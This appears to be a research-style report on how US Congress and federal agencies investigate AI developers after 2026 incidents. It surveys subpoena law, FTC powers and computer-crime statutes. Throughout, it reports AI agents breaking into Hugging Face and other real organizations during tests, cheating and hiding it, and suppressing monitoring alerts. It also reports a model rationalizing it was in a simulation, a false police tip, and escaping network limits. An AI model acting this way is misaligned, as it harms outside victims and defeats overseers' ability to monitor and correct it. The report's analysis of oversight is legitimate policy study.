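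After the Hugging Face breach, about 40 organizations signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), calling for an immediate congressional investigation. They also argued for federal safety rules and for the states' right to pass stronger ones. The letter is dated July 31, the same day Ogles and Ramirez requested a briefing, so it is very unlikely to have prompted their request. Several signatories were climate and environmental groups with no obvious expertise in AI security, so their support shows that the coalition was broad but adds no evidence.

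### Deaths and harm to children

On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Senate subcommittee that AI chatbots had harmed their children. Two of them had lost sons to suicide. Matthew Raine's son Adam, 16, had confided in ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, 14, had become attached to a character on the companion app Character.AI. Two days later, Senator Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, demanded documents from more technology companies (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

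The parents' testimony enlarged an investigation that Hawley had opened in August 2025 with a letter to Meta. The letter concerned what Sun Times News' *Hawley launches investigation into Meta for training its AI Chatbots* described as new reporting that Meta's chatbots engaged children in romantic and "sensual" exchanges. Five days before the hearing, the FTC had also ordered seven companies to supply information about their chatbots. The parents' testimony added two named victims and gave senators a reason to treat the matter as urgent.

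The attorneys general of California and Delaware also responded to the deaths, in a letter to OpenAI's board that cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to recent suicides (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Too Much Chatter?*, 2025). They had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them to review its restructuring plan. Harm to children can prompt quick action even when nobody dies. In January 2026, California sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualized images of adults and possibly minors made with its chatbot Grok (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

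A death leads to an investigation of an AI company only after someone connects the two. In the case of a shooting at Florida State University, the connection came from the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Florida prosecutors read them and opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI the year after the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

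### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have caused almost no direct harm. Anthropic disclosed the wider problem on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unauthorized actions its models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

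The police called the two months that passed before the company detected and reported the tip "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s story *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Their complaint makes sense even though the tip did no damage. A department could waste days on a convincing false lead or question an innocent person, so it needs to know quickly that the source was a machine. Anthropic could not have warned the police before it found the problem, so part of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than candor, though outsiders would find it hard to tell which was to blame.

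### What passes without a call

Incidents with no outside victim and no press coverage of their own seldom lead to a call for investigation. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real external accounts or services during the institute's tests, though the task required neither. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, identified a separate case in which models got onto the internet after being told they had no access. The House Democrats' August 10 letter about Hugging Face mentions both findings, but only as supporting material.

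Officials tend to learn of minor incidents while investigating a major one. The House Democrats asked OpenAI how often in the past year an agent had acted outside its authorized limits. Alabama demanded records of every unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no limit on dates. If OpenAI answered in full, dozens of events that had not prompted a letter on their own would come under investigation.

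Few recorded AI incidents seem to lead to an official inquiry. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before. Its count came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that volunteers and others submit and editors review. There is no matching count of official inquiries, but some of that year's incidents certainly led to them, such as the robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and several crashes of automated cars. If 10 to 20 incidents did, which is a guess, that would be roughly 4% to 9% of those recorded.

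Even a careful count would probably make the share of incidents that lead to an inquiry look much higher than it is. The database and legislators both rely heavily on news stories, so the publicity that gets an incident recorded also makes an inquiry more likely. The count also leaves out incidents that companies never reveal.

Other biases push the estimate the opposite way. Agencies often keep investigations confidential, an inquiry may open a year after the event, as in Florida, and a single inquiry may cover many incidents. The estimate also depends on the database. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find events in news coverage worldwide, has much larger totals, so using it would make inquiries look rarer still. Neither source weights its entries by severity, so a fake celebrity video and a fatal crash can each count as one.

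### Publicity, politics and severity

A skeptic could argue that calls for investigation track headlines and political advantage more than harm, and the timing partly supports this. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother testified to the Senate 19 months later. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and was the subject of a Senate hearing within 71 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because Character.AI's responsibility was disputed in a way that OpenAI's was not, and because the public heard little about Setzer's death until his mother sued in October 2024. Even after the lawsuit, it took 11 months for her to testify.

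Politics affects who signs which letters. All 15 attorneys general who wrote on August 3 were Republicans (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*). On August 10, 29 House Democrats signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Several of those calling for investigations also had bills to promote. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced one in 2025 to make developers submit information on advanced models to the Department of Energy, and Blumenthal cited OpenAI's failures in his letter as proof that it was needed. In the week of the Senate letters, Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of a bill to ban "superintelligent AI".

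The usual reply is that legislators have few other ways to find out. They do not receive a company's internal alerts, and California's reporting law covers only a narrow set of events. Ogles and Ramirez learned from the news that OpenAI had missed the attack, and their request was bipartisan. The severity of an incident also depends on more than the harm already done. In another letter of August 10, quoted by Common Dreams, House Democrats called the incidents serious in themselves and a possible warning of "much more serious problems". An agent that breaks into one company could break into a hospital, so it is reasonable to look closely at a case that happened to end well.

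The reply explains why publicity comes first, but it isn't evidence that officials choose well among the incidents they hear about. The evidence here suggests that publicity determines whether anyone calls for an investigation, while severity mostly affects how strongly they word the call. Party politics seems to matter less than either, since both parties made the same demands of OpenAI within ten days of each other. Better reporting of incidents to governments would make these calls depend less on publicity, but until that happens, a serious incident that nobody writes about will probably go uninvestigated.

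### The cost of disclosing

This gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Alabama's lawyers based parts of their subpoena on OpenAI's blog post about the breach, and specified its wording as of August 6 in case the post changed. When OpenAI answered the House Democrats on August 31, Casar responded to a footnote mentioning earlier activity in May and June by asking for a count. In California's lawsuit, according to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The report was safety research that other developers could learn from, and OpenAI might have avoided trouble by not publishing it.

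Staying silent can also hurt a company, but only if the incident comes to light. OpenAI's delay in acknowledging its agents' use of a German wiki gave Blumenthal another question to ask, and the Philadelphia police were angrier about the wait than about the tip. If a company's agents break into someone else's servers, the victim may notice, so early disclosure is safer. If the agents never leave the company's own network and only its staff know, the company can expect more scrutiny for disclosing the incident than for saying nothing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic kept disclosing incidents into the autumn, which suggests that the prospect of scrutiny is not an overwhelming deterrent. By then, however, reporters and volunteer researchers were searching for traces of the companies' agents, so neither company could count on keeping an incident secret.

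## What can Congress make an AI company disclose?

A congressional committee can compel an AI company to hand over almost any record that is relevant to possible legislation, including internal messages, test logs and trade secrets. It needs a subpoena to do so, and the majority party controls subpoenas in both chambers. As far as public records and news coverage show, no committee had issued one over the 2026 incidents by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore chose what to tell Congress, and both left out a lot.

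### From a letter to a subpoena

Most congressional inquiries start with a letter. If a committee or subcommittee chair signs it, the company's lawyers know that a subpoena could follow. They usually negotiate with the committee's staff, sometimes for weeks, over which records to search, what dates to cover and how to keep the material confidential. Many inquiries end at this stage, or with a hearing where witnesses appear voluntarily.

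Senate rules give every standing committee and subcommittee the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, but let each committee decide who must approve a subpoena. Some committees let the chair act alone, while others require a vote or the consent of the ranking member, the minority party's senior member. In the House, a committee or subcommittee authorizes a subpoena by majority vote, unless the full committee has delegated that power to its chair, as most have.

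Minority members chair no committees and lack the votes to authorize a subpoena, but they can propose one and pass it if enough majority members join them. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, moved in a House Oversight subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the motion passed with the votes of three Republicans and the Democrats. Lee later signed the House letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Greg Casar, who led those letters, also sits on the Oversight Committee, so he could propose a subpoena too.

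An AI company can receive a subpoena without any incident if a committee chair is willing to issue one. Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had subpoenaed Sam Altman in November 2025. Jordan wanted to know about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over rules that he thought could restrict Americans' speech.

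### What a committee may demand

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress's power to make laws includes the power to investigate. A Senate committee was examining why a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute corruption, and it subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally Daugherty refused to appear, and the Senate ordered his arrest. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that a legislature cannot write sensible laws without information and that people often won't provide it unless compelled. The Senate had not named any bill it was considering, but the Court found it sufficient that Congress could legislate on the subject.

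*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House subpoenas for President Trump's financial records. The Court repeated that a subpoena needs a "valid legislative purpose". Congress may not use one merely to expose someone's affairs, or to enforce the law, which is a job for prosecutors and courts. The Court added a stricter test for a president's papers. Judges must ask whether Congress really needs the president's information, whether the demand is broader than necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how heavy a burden it would place on the president. That test exists because Congress and the president are rival branches of government, so OpenAI could not rely on it. A company has only the general rule, which Congress can satisfy fairly easily.

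A subpoena over the Hugging Face incident would very probably be lawful, because members have already introduced bills on AI safety. The riskiest thing a committee could do is sound like a prosecutor. In the August letter released by Representative Casar's office, the House Democrats called for a full investigation "into OpenAI's culpability". OpenAI's lawyers could quote that phrase to argue that Congress itself wanted to try the company. They would probably lose, because courts seldom examine members' motives when there is a plausible legislative purpose.

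Privileges protect a company less before Congress than in court. The privilege against self-incrimination belongs to people, so Altman could invoke it when testifying, but OpenAI could not use it to withhold records. Committees have long maintained that they do not have to honor attorney-client privilege. In *Mazars*, however, the Court listed it among the protections that subpoena recipients keep, and company lawyers now cite that passage. The dispute could matter for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike to help investigate it.

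A company generally cannot refuse to give a congressional committee information because it is a trade secret. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it withheld training details from the outside team's public report, but it could not refuse a committee on that ground alone. It could ask the committee to keep the material confidential, but it would have little recourse if a member then read it aloud in the Senate, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say there.

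### Refusing, and lying

Only a vote of the full House or Senate can send a contempt case to the Justice Department, which in practice decides whether to prosecute. It prosecuted two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying the House committee on the January 6 attack. It declined to prosecute two others the House had cited for contempt.

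A 1978 law lets the Senate seek a court order to get documents. The Senate used it against Backpage, a classified-ads website that a Senate subcommittee was investigating over child sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive in October 2015. He refused to comply, and the Senate voted 96–0 the following March to go to court. The company's efforts to delay ended in September 2016, when the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The subcommittee received more than a million pages, and its report in January 2017 showed that Backpage had edited ads to remove signs of crime.

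A determined Senate can get a technology company's internal records, but it may need almost a year. The House has no equivalent statute, though it has sued after passing a resolution. Its subpoenas also lapse when a Congress ends, next on January 3, 2027.

Lying to a congressional investigation carries up to five years in prison, whether or not the witness is under oath. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees. The false-statements law applies only to official inquiries, so it probably covers a reply to Hawley, who wrote as a subcommittee chair, but not one to Casar and his colleagues, who wrote as individual members. Omissions are much harder to prosecute than false statements, because prosecutors generally have to show that the company had a duty to disclose what it left out.

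Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to investigate a subject. This is useful to the minority party because the GAO gives requests from ranking members, the senior minority members of committees, the same priority as requests from chairs. But its right to information mostly covers federal agencies and companies that receive federal money. It could examine how the FBI or the government's cybersecurity agency handled the Hugging Face breach, but it could not normally demand OpenAI's test logs. Its reviews often take many months.

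### What Congress asked for in 2026

| Date | Request | Deadline | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | House subcommittee leaders ask OpenAI for a briefing | None | Not public |
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | August 24 | Reply on August 31 |
| August 10 | 22 House Democrats send Anthropic 17 questions | August 24 | Reply on August 24 |
| September 2 | Casar asks both companies for fuller answers | September 15 | No public reply |
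| September 9 | Blumenthal sends OpenAI seven questions | September 24 | No public reply |
| September 9 | Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions and a request for documents | October 1 | No public reply |
| September | Hawley's subcommittee invites Altman to testify | September 30 | Declined |
| October 29 | 20 House Democrats send OpenAI 11 sets of questions | November 13 | No public reply |

Companies often answer committees in private, so the lack of a public reply does not prove that a company ignored the letter. OpenAI may have given Hawley documents that his staff are still reading.

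### What the House Democrats learned

Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the August letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the August letter to Anthropic. Stanciuc reported that 51 had signed the two letters, but that figure counts those 22 members twice.

Casar and his colleagues asked both companies to publish their logs, and neither did. According to Casar, OpenAI mostly referred the members to already public material, including its conference talk, its blog post and the outside researchers' report. He listed nine points the company had not addressed, including what happened to the credentials and data its models took, whether it had told law enforcement about the breach, and whether the safeguards required by its own safety policy were in place before the test began.

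Anthropic's case was different because its models had apparently misjudged where they were. According to the letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Three Claude models, which had been told they were offline, then broke into three real organizations. Anthropic classed the break-ins as operational failures, not alignment failures (cases in which a model's aims differ from what its developer intended), because the models had written as they worked that they thought the internet was simulated.

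Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behavior. The House Democrats therefore asked whether the company had tested the models' stated belief in any other way, such as by examining their internal activity or rerunning the tests with something changed.

Anthropic replied on time and gave some substantive information. It wrote that its model Mythos 5 had correctly recognized that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if the environment were real, and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" (quoted in Casar, 2026). Anthropic said that the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months and that it began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement. It also mentioned follow-up experiments on the models' beliefs, but gave few results. Casar complained that Anthropic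 had not fully answered most of the 17 questions, including how one model had tried to obtain money and how close it came to succeeding.

The best evidence that a company's reply to a letter can leave out relevant information came in October. One of the August questions to OpenAI was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of such an incident. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the new letter that Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent on October 29. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's August reply did not mention any of this.

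If that account is right, OpenAI left out one of the most important facts that Congress had asked for, and Congress learned of it from a newspaper. The company probably broke no law by leaving it out. A subpoena for messages about monitoring might have uncovered the warnings, but only if someone had written them down.

The October letter was mainly about three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the outside team that had reviewed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. Either way, the firings may make other employees more careful about talking to outsiders, and members of Congress rely on employees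 who speak out when they have no subpoena. A footnote in Blumenthal's September letter, for instance, links to a public post by Korbak.

The 20 Democrats also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. Even a subpoena could not have forced OpenAI to do that, because Congress can investigate to get information but has to pass a law to make a company change what it does.

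### The Senate inquiry

Blumenthal wrote as an individual senator in the minority. Four of his seven questions were about the summer's incidents and the outside review of them. He also asked about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched six days earlier while disclosing that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. He wanted to know why the company had released a model that was better at evading oversight just weeks after its agents had evaded it. His last question was whether OpenAI's board or management had rejected any advice from the company's Safety and Security Committee. The answer would help show whether the committee has any influence, which outsiders have no other obvious way to learn.

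Hawley had more power because he chairs the subcommittee. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless". Stanciuc (2026) noted that the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own timeline, in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. According to Kapko, Hawley also asked who is liable when an AI system "goes rogue". That question is more for lawmakers than for Altman, but it gave the inquiry a clear legislative purpose.

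In a brief response, an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Hawley had criticized that report for its redactions.

Liu reported Hawley's statement that Altman also turned down an invitation to the September 30 hearing. Hawley could have sought a subpoena. His subcommittee is part of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which in recent Congresses has required its chair to get the ranking member's consent or win a committee vote before issuing a subpoena. A similar rule for subcommittees would give Hawley's ranking member, Andy Kim of New Jersey, a say. Kim seemed just as worried as Hawley, and told the hearing that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Hawley's own party may be the bigger obstacle. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described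 his call for new AI regulation as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

### What the witnesses said

The five witnesses Liu quoted were a law professor, a cybersecurity executive and the heads of three AI research groups. None worked for an AI developer. They testified about some things that had happened and others they expected to happen.

Chris Painter of METR summed up the outside team's finding by calling the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat and hide it. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's machinery and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette argued that AI is making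 such attacks faster and easier but has not led to new kinds of attack.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," replied Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand. This is a concern for investigators because the outside review of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning.

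Other testimony was prediction. Hobbhahn thought that leading developers could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building their successors. Both forecasts are reasons to legislate, but they don't help establish what went wrong in July.

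Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, thought that existing law on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices might already cover the incident. He still wanted a new statute because courts would take a long time to resolve conflicting cases without one. He suggested holding companies strictly liable, even if they were not careless, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley favored something similar and was preparing a bill.

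Senators disagreed most clearly about China, and not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that China would not pause but also wanted stronger safeguards. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let autonomous agents operate freely in its economy.

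Gallego has a point about China's public internet, but a government can censor its citizens and still take risks in its own laboratories. None of the five witnesses specialized in China, so the hearing did little to settle the matter. The argument about competition with China is also much stronger against a pause in development than against disclosure. OpenAI would give Chinese rivals little advantage by showing a Senate committee its staff's messages from June 27, the day they let the test continue.

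### The 2025 request to Anthropic

Congress had already tried to question an AI company's chief executive about an incident. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack* listed similar requests to the heads of Google Cloud and of Quantum Xchange, a security company.

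Amodei did not appear. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to a hearing on December 17. Graham was probably a better witness for technical detail, since he knew the subject and could answer follow-up questions. A chief executive is the right witness for decisions made at the top, such as whether to delay a release to improve monitoring.

Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate in 2025. It had caught foreign attackers misusing its product, so the hearing was about attackers whom both Congress and the company opposed. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents were the attackers, and the company was facing a lawsuit over the breach in which the plaintiffs could use any testimony Altman gave.

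### Are the hearings theater?

Critics of Congress often dismiss such hearings as theater, and the September 30 hearing gives them plenty of evidence. The man best placed to answer for OpenAI did not attend and faced no legal penalty. Painter's figures on the agents largely repeated a report that METR had helped publish five weeks earlier. Hawley used the hearing to promote his bill. ABC News also noted that Congress had done little with the recommendations of its last major AI working group, which reported in 2024. Even a sympathetic article, Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026), had "only a start" in its headline.

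The minority's demand for hearings was also partly for show. On August 10, nineteen House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings where AI chief executives would testify under oath, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office. They could not force him to, and three days earlier President Trump had complained that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", as The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reported.

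But the letters did lead Anthropic to explain in writing how one of its models had reasoned its way out of a correct conclusion, and Casar's reply made part of that explanation easy to find. The detailed questions to OpenAI also made it possible to see what the company had left out. Because House Democrats had asked in August about internal warnings, it was clear in October that OpenAI had skipped the question. The hearing achieved less, but it presented technical findings to senators who might never have read METR's report and let them question witnesses who had no product to defend.

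The criticism that Congress's inquiries are theater is about half right. Congress has asked useful questions and uncovered a few new facts, but most of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies, outside researchers and the press. A narrow subpoena would better test what Congress can do. It could cover the staff messages about the June 27 alert, the exact instructions given to the agents and any written warnings about monitoring. OpenAI could probably find those records within days, and it would have few legal grounds for withholding them.

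## Which federal agencies can investigate an AI developer?

Federal agencies can compel an AI developer to hand over records that Congress has so far only requested. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this power in October 2026, when it demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic provide documents about safety incidents. But each agency can investigate only for the purposes set out in the laws it enforces, such as protecting consumers or punishing crime. No agency has a general duty under those laws to find out why an AI incident happened.

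| Agency and power | What it can compel | What it needs first | Known use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, written answers, testimony | A resolution by the commissioners | OpenAI in 2023; OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| FTC: Section 6(b) studies | Special reports | A resolution, but no suspected violation | Five companies in 2024; seven in 2025 |
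| Justice Department and FBI: computer crime | Documents and testimony through a grand jury; searches | Little for a grand jury subpoena; probable cause for a search warrant | No confirmed case over the 2026 incidents |
| Securities and Exchange Commission: misleading investors | Documents, testimony | A formal order of investigation | OpenAI, reportedly, in 2024 |
| Commerce Department: export controls | A license before technology reaches foreigners; export records | No public showing | Anthropic in June 2026 |
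| Commerce Department: its AI testing center | Nothing | The developer's agreement | Voluntary tests |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Limited information, mostly from victims of attacks | Depends on the power | None known |

### The FTC's power over consumer harm

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant harm under either test.

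The FTC needs little justification to demand information from a company. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that courts should enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court added that an agency could act on nothing more than "official curiosity". A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a civil investigative demand, and can then resist it in court, but the legal standard favors the agency.

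The FTC's powers are weaker once an investigation ends. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main method of winning refunds for consumers in court. It usually gets an order that forbids the conduct, often for 20 years, with fines if the company breaks it.

The Hugging Face incident does not fit easily within the FTC's consumer protection role, because the main victim was another technology company. Deception is probably the easier theory to argue. If OpenAI told customers that it tested its models securely while its staff knew that agents were getting out, the FTC could argue that the company had misled them. The FTC would then have a reason to examine the test itself, but only as far as the test contradicted what OpenAI had told customers.

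### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023, a few months after a campaign group's complaint, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. The FTC asked whether ChatGPT had harmed people's reputations by making false statements about them, and requested details of any complaints about this. The other main subject was data security, including the software bug from that March. Sam Altman said publicly that the company was confident it followed the law and would work with the agency.

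By early December 2026, more than three years later, the FTC had not published any findings from this investigation, announced a complaint or settlement, or said whether the case was still open. The public knew about the demand only because someone leaked it to *The Washington Post*.

The change of administration may have ended the FTC's investigation of OpenAI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the agency later canceled a 2024 settlement order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool people had used to produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had opposed that order when it was made. The Rytr case was public, but if the FTC dropped the OpenAI investigation for similar reasons, outsiders might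 not find out.

### The study of companion chatbots

The FTC's other early action was a study, for which it used Section 6(b) in September 2025 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, according to the FTC. The *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to explain, among other things, how it made money from users' engagement with AI companions, enforced age limits, and tested and monitored the chatbots' effects.

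These orders were compulsory, but the FTC did not have to suspect any of the seven companies of breaking the law. Section 6(b) is the closest thing the agency has to a safety investigator's power because it lets the FTC ask how an industry works before deciding whether anyone did wrong. The FTC can still follow a study with a case, so companies have only limited protection. Meador, one of the three commissioners, wrote that if "targeted law enforcement inquiries" later showed violations, the agency should not hesitate to act.

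The FTC had published no findings from this study by early December 2026. Ferguson told MLex in June that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", which would be much faster than the usual five years. He said the FTC had picked only a few companies so that it could publish the report before the industry changed completely. He also said data was "already arriving", about eight months after the original deadline. Companies often negotiate extensions, so an investigation can be slow even when a compulsory order sets a 45-day limit.

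The FTC had already used Section 6(b) on AI developers once, in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships. Its staff published a report on that study, which was about competition, a year later. The FTC could order a similar study of how developers contain their agents during tests without accusing anyone first.

### The 2026 investigation

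In June, Ferguson told MLex that he wanted to understand the chatbot market before suing anyone and didn't "want to learn about the market through enforcement." But the FTC chose enforcement, and on September 30 it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers since that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

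The Hugging Face incident may not have prompted the FTC's investigation. Yang (杨), summarizing *New York Post* reporting in the Chinese article *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, writes that Ferguson began the investigation before the incident became known and that the incident sped it up. But the same article quotes an FTC official who said the investigation began "several weeks" before late September. These dates don't fit together well, and the agency has not given an exact one.

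On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials is consistent with a deception case. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency confirmed the demands to reporters but declined to say more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

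Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not name the companies. Altman had been able to decline the Senate's invitation a month earlier, but an executive who ignores an FTC demand can end up in court.

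Yang also lists METR among the organizations under investigation. Two of its staff helped review the Hugging Face incident. The FTC could have a legitimate interest in METR's records, because OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning the outside team could publish. The FTC could use a civil investigative demand to obtain the fuller private version of the team's report. But METR does this work voluntarily, and if reviewing an incident makes a nonprofit the subject of a federal investigation, other groups may decline to review future incidents.

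The FTC official quoted by Yang said that existing law was sufficient and that the agency was not asking companies to stop or change anything. The official also accused Democrats of wanting to destroy the technology, which is an odd comment to make about a neutral inquiry. The agency was hiring for its technology office to support the investigation, after dismissing some of the technical staff who had joined under the previous chair. It may not have enough people who can interpret the more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged. By early December, the agency had published no findings in this investigation either.

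### Computer crime and the Hugging Face incident

The Justice Department could treat the breach as a crime under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The department has stronger powers to gather evidence than any other federal body. Prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in secret, to subpoena documents and witnesses, and the FBI can search offices and seize computers if a judge finds probable cause.

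One of the act's basic offenses is to access a computer intentionally and without authorization and thereby obtain information. Most of the elements are easy to match to OpenAI's own account:

| Element | Evidence from July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A "protected computer", which in practice includes almost any machine on the internet | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers | Yes |
| Access without authorization | Agents used exposed credentials and security flaws | Yes |
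| Obtaining information | Agents took internal data and four private code repositories | Yes |
| Intentional access | The agents meant to get in, but no person told them to | Doubtful |

The other hacking offenses that might apply require damage, and there is some evidence of that too. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, reports that the agents altered a private repository and that Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its credentials and hire forensic specialists. The article argues that prosecutors have brought cases over much less. Its examples include the activist Aaron Swartz, whom they charged with 13 felonies for bulk downloading academic articles that he was entitled to read.

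The comparison with Swartz shows how broad the statute is, but he was a person who meant to download the articles. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) said that what the agents did would be a crime if a human had knowingly done it. The London firm Mishcon de Reya reached much the same view in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Whether the intrusion was a crime therefore depends on whose intent counts.

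### Why intent is hard to prove

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, because the law does not treat it as a person. A company can be, but prosecutors normally have to show that an employee committed the crime while doing the company's business and at least partly for its benefit. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* observes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

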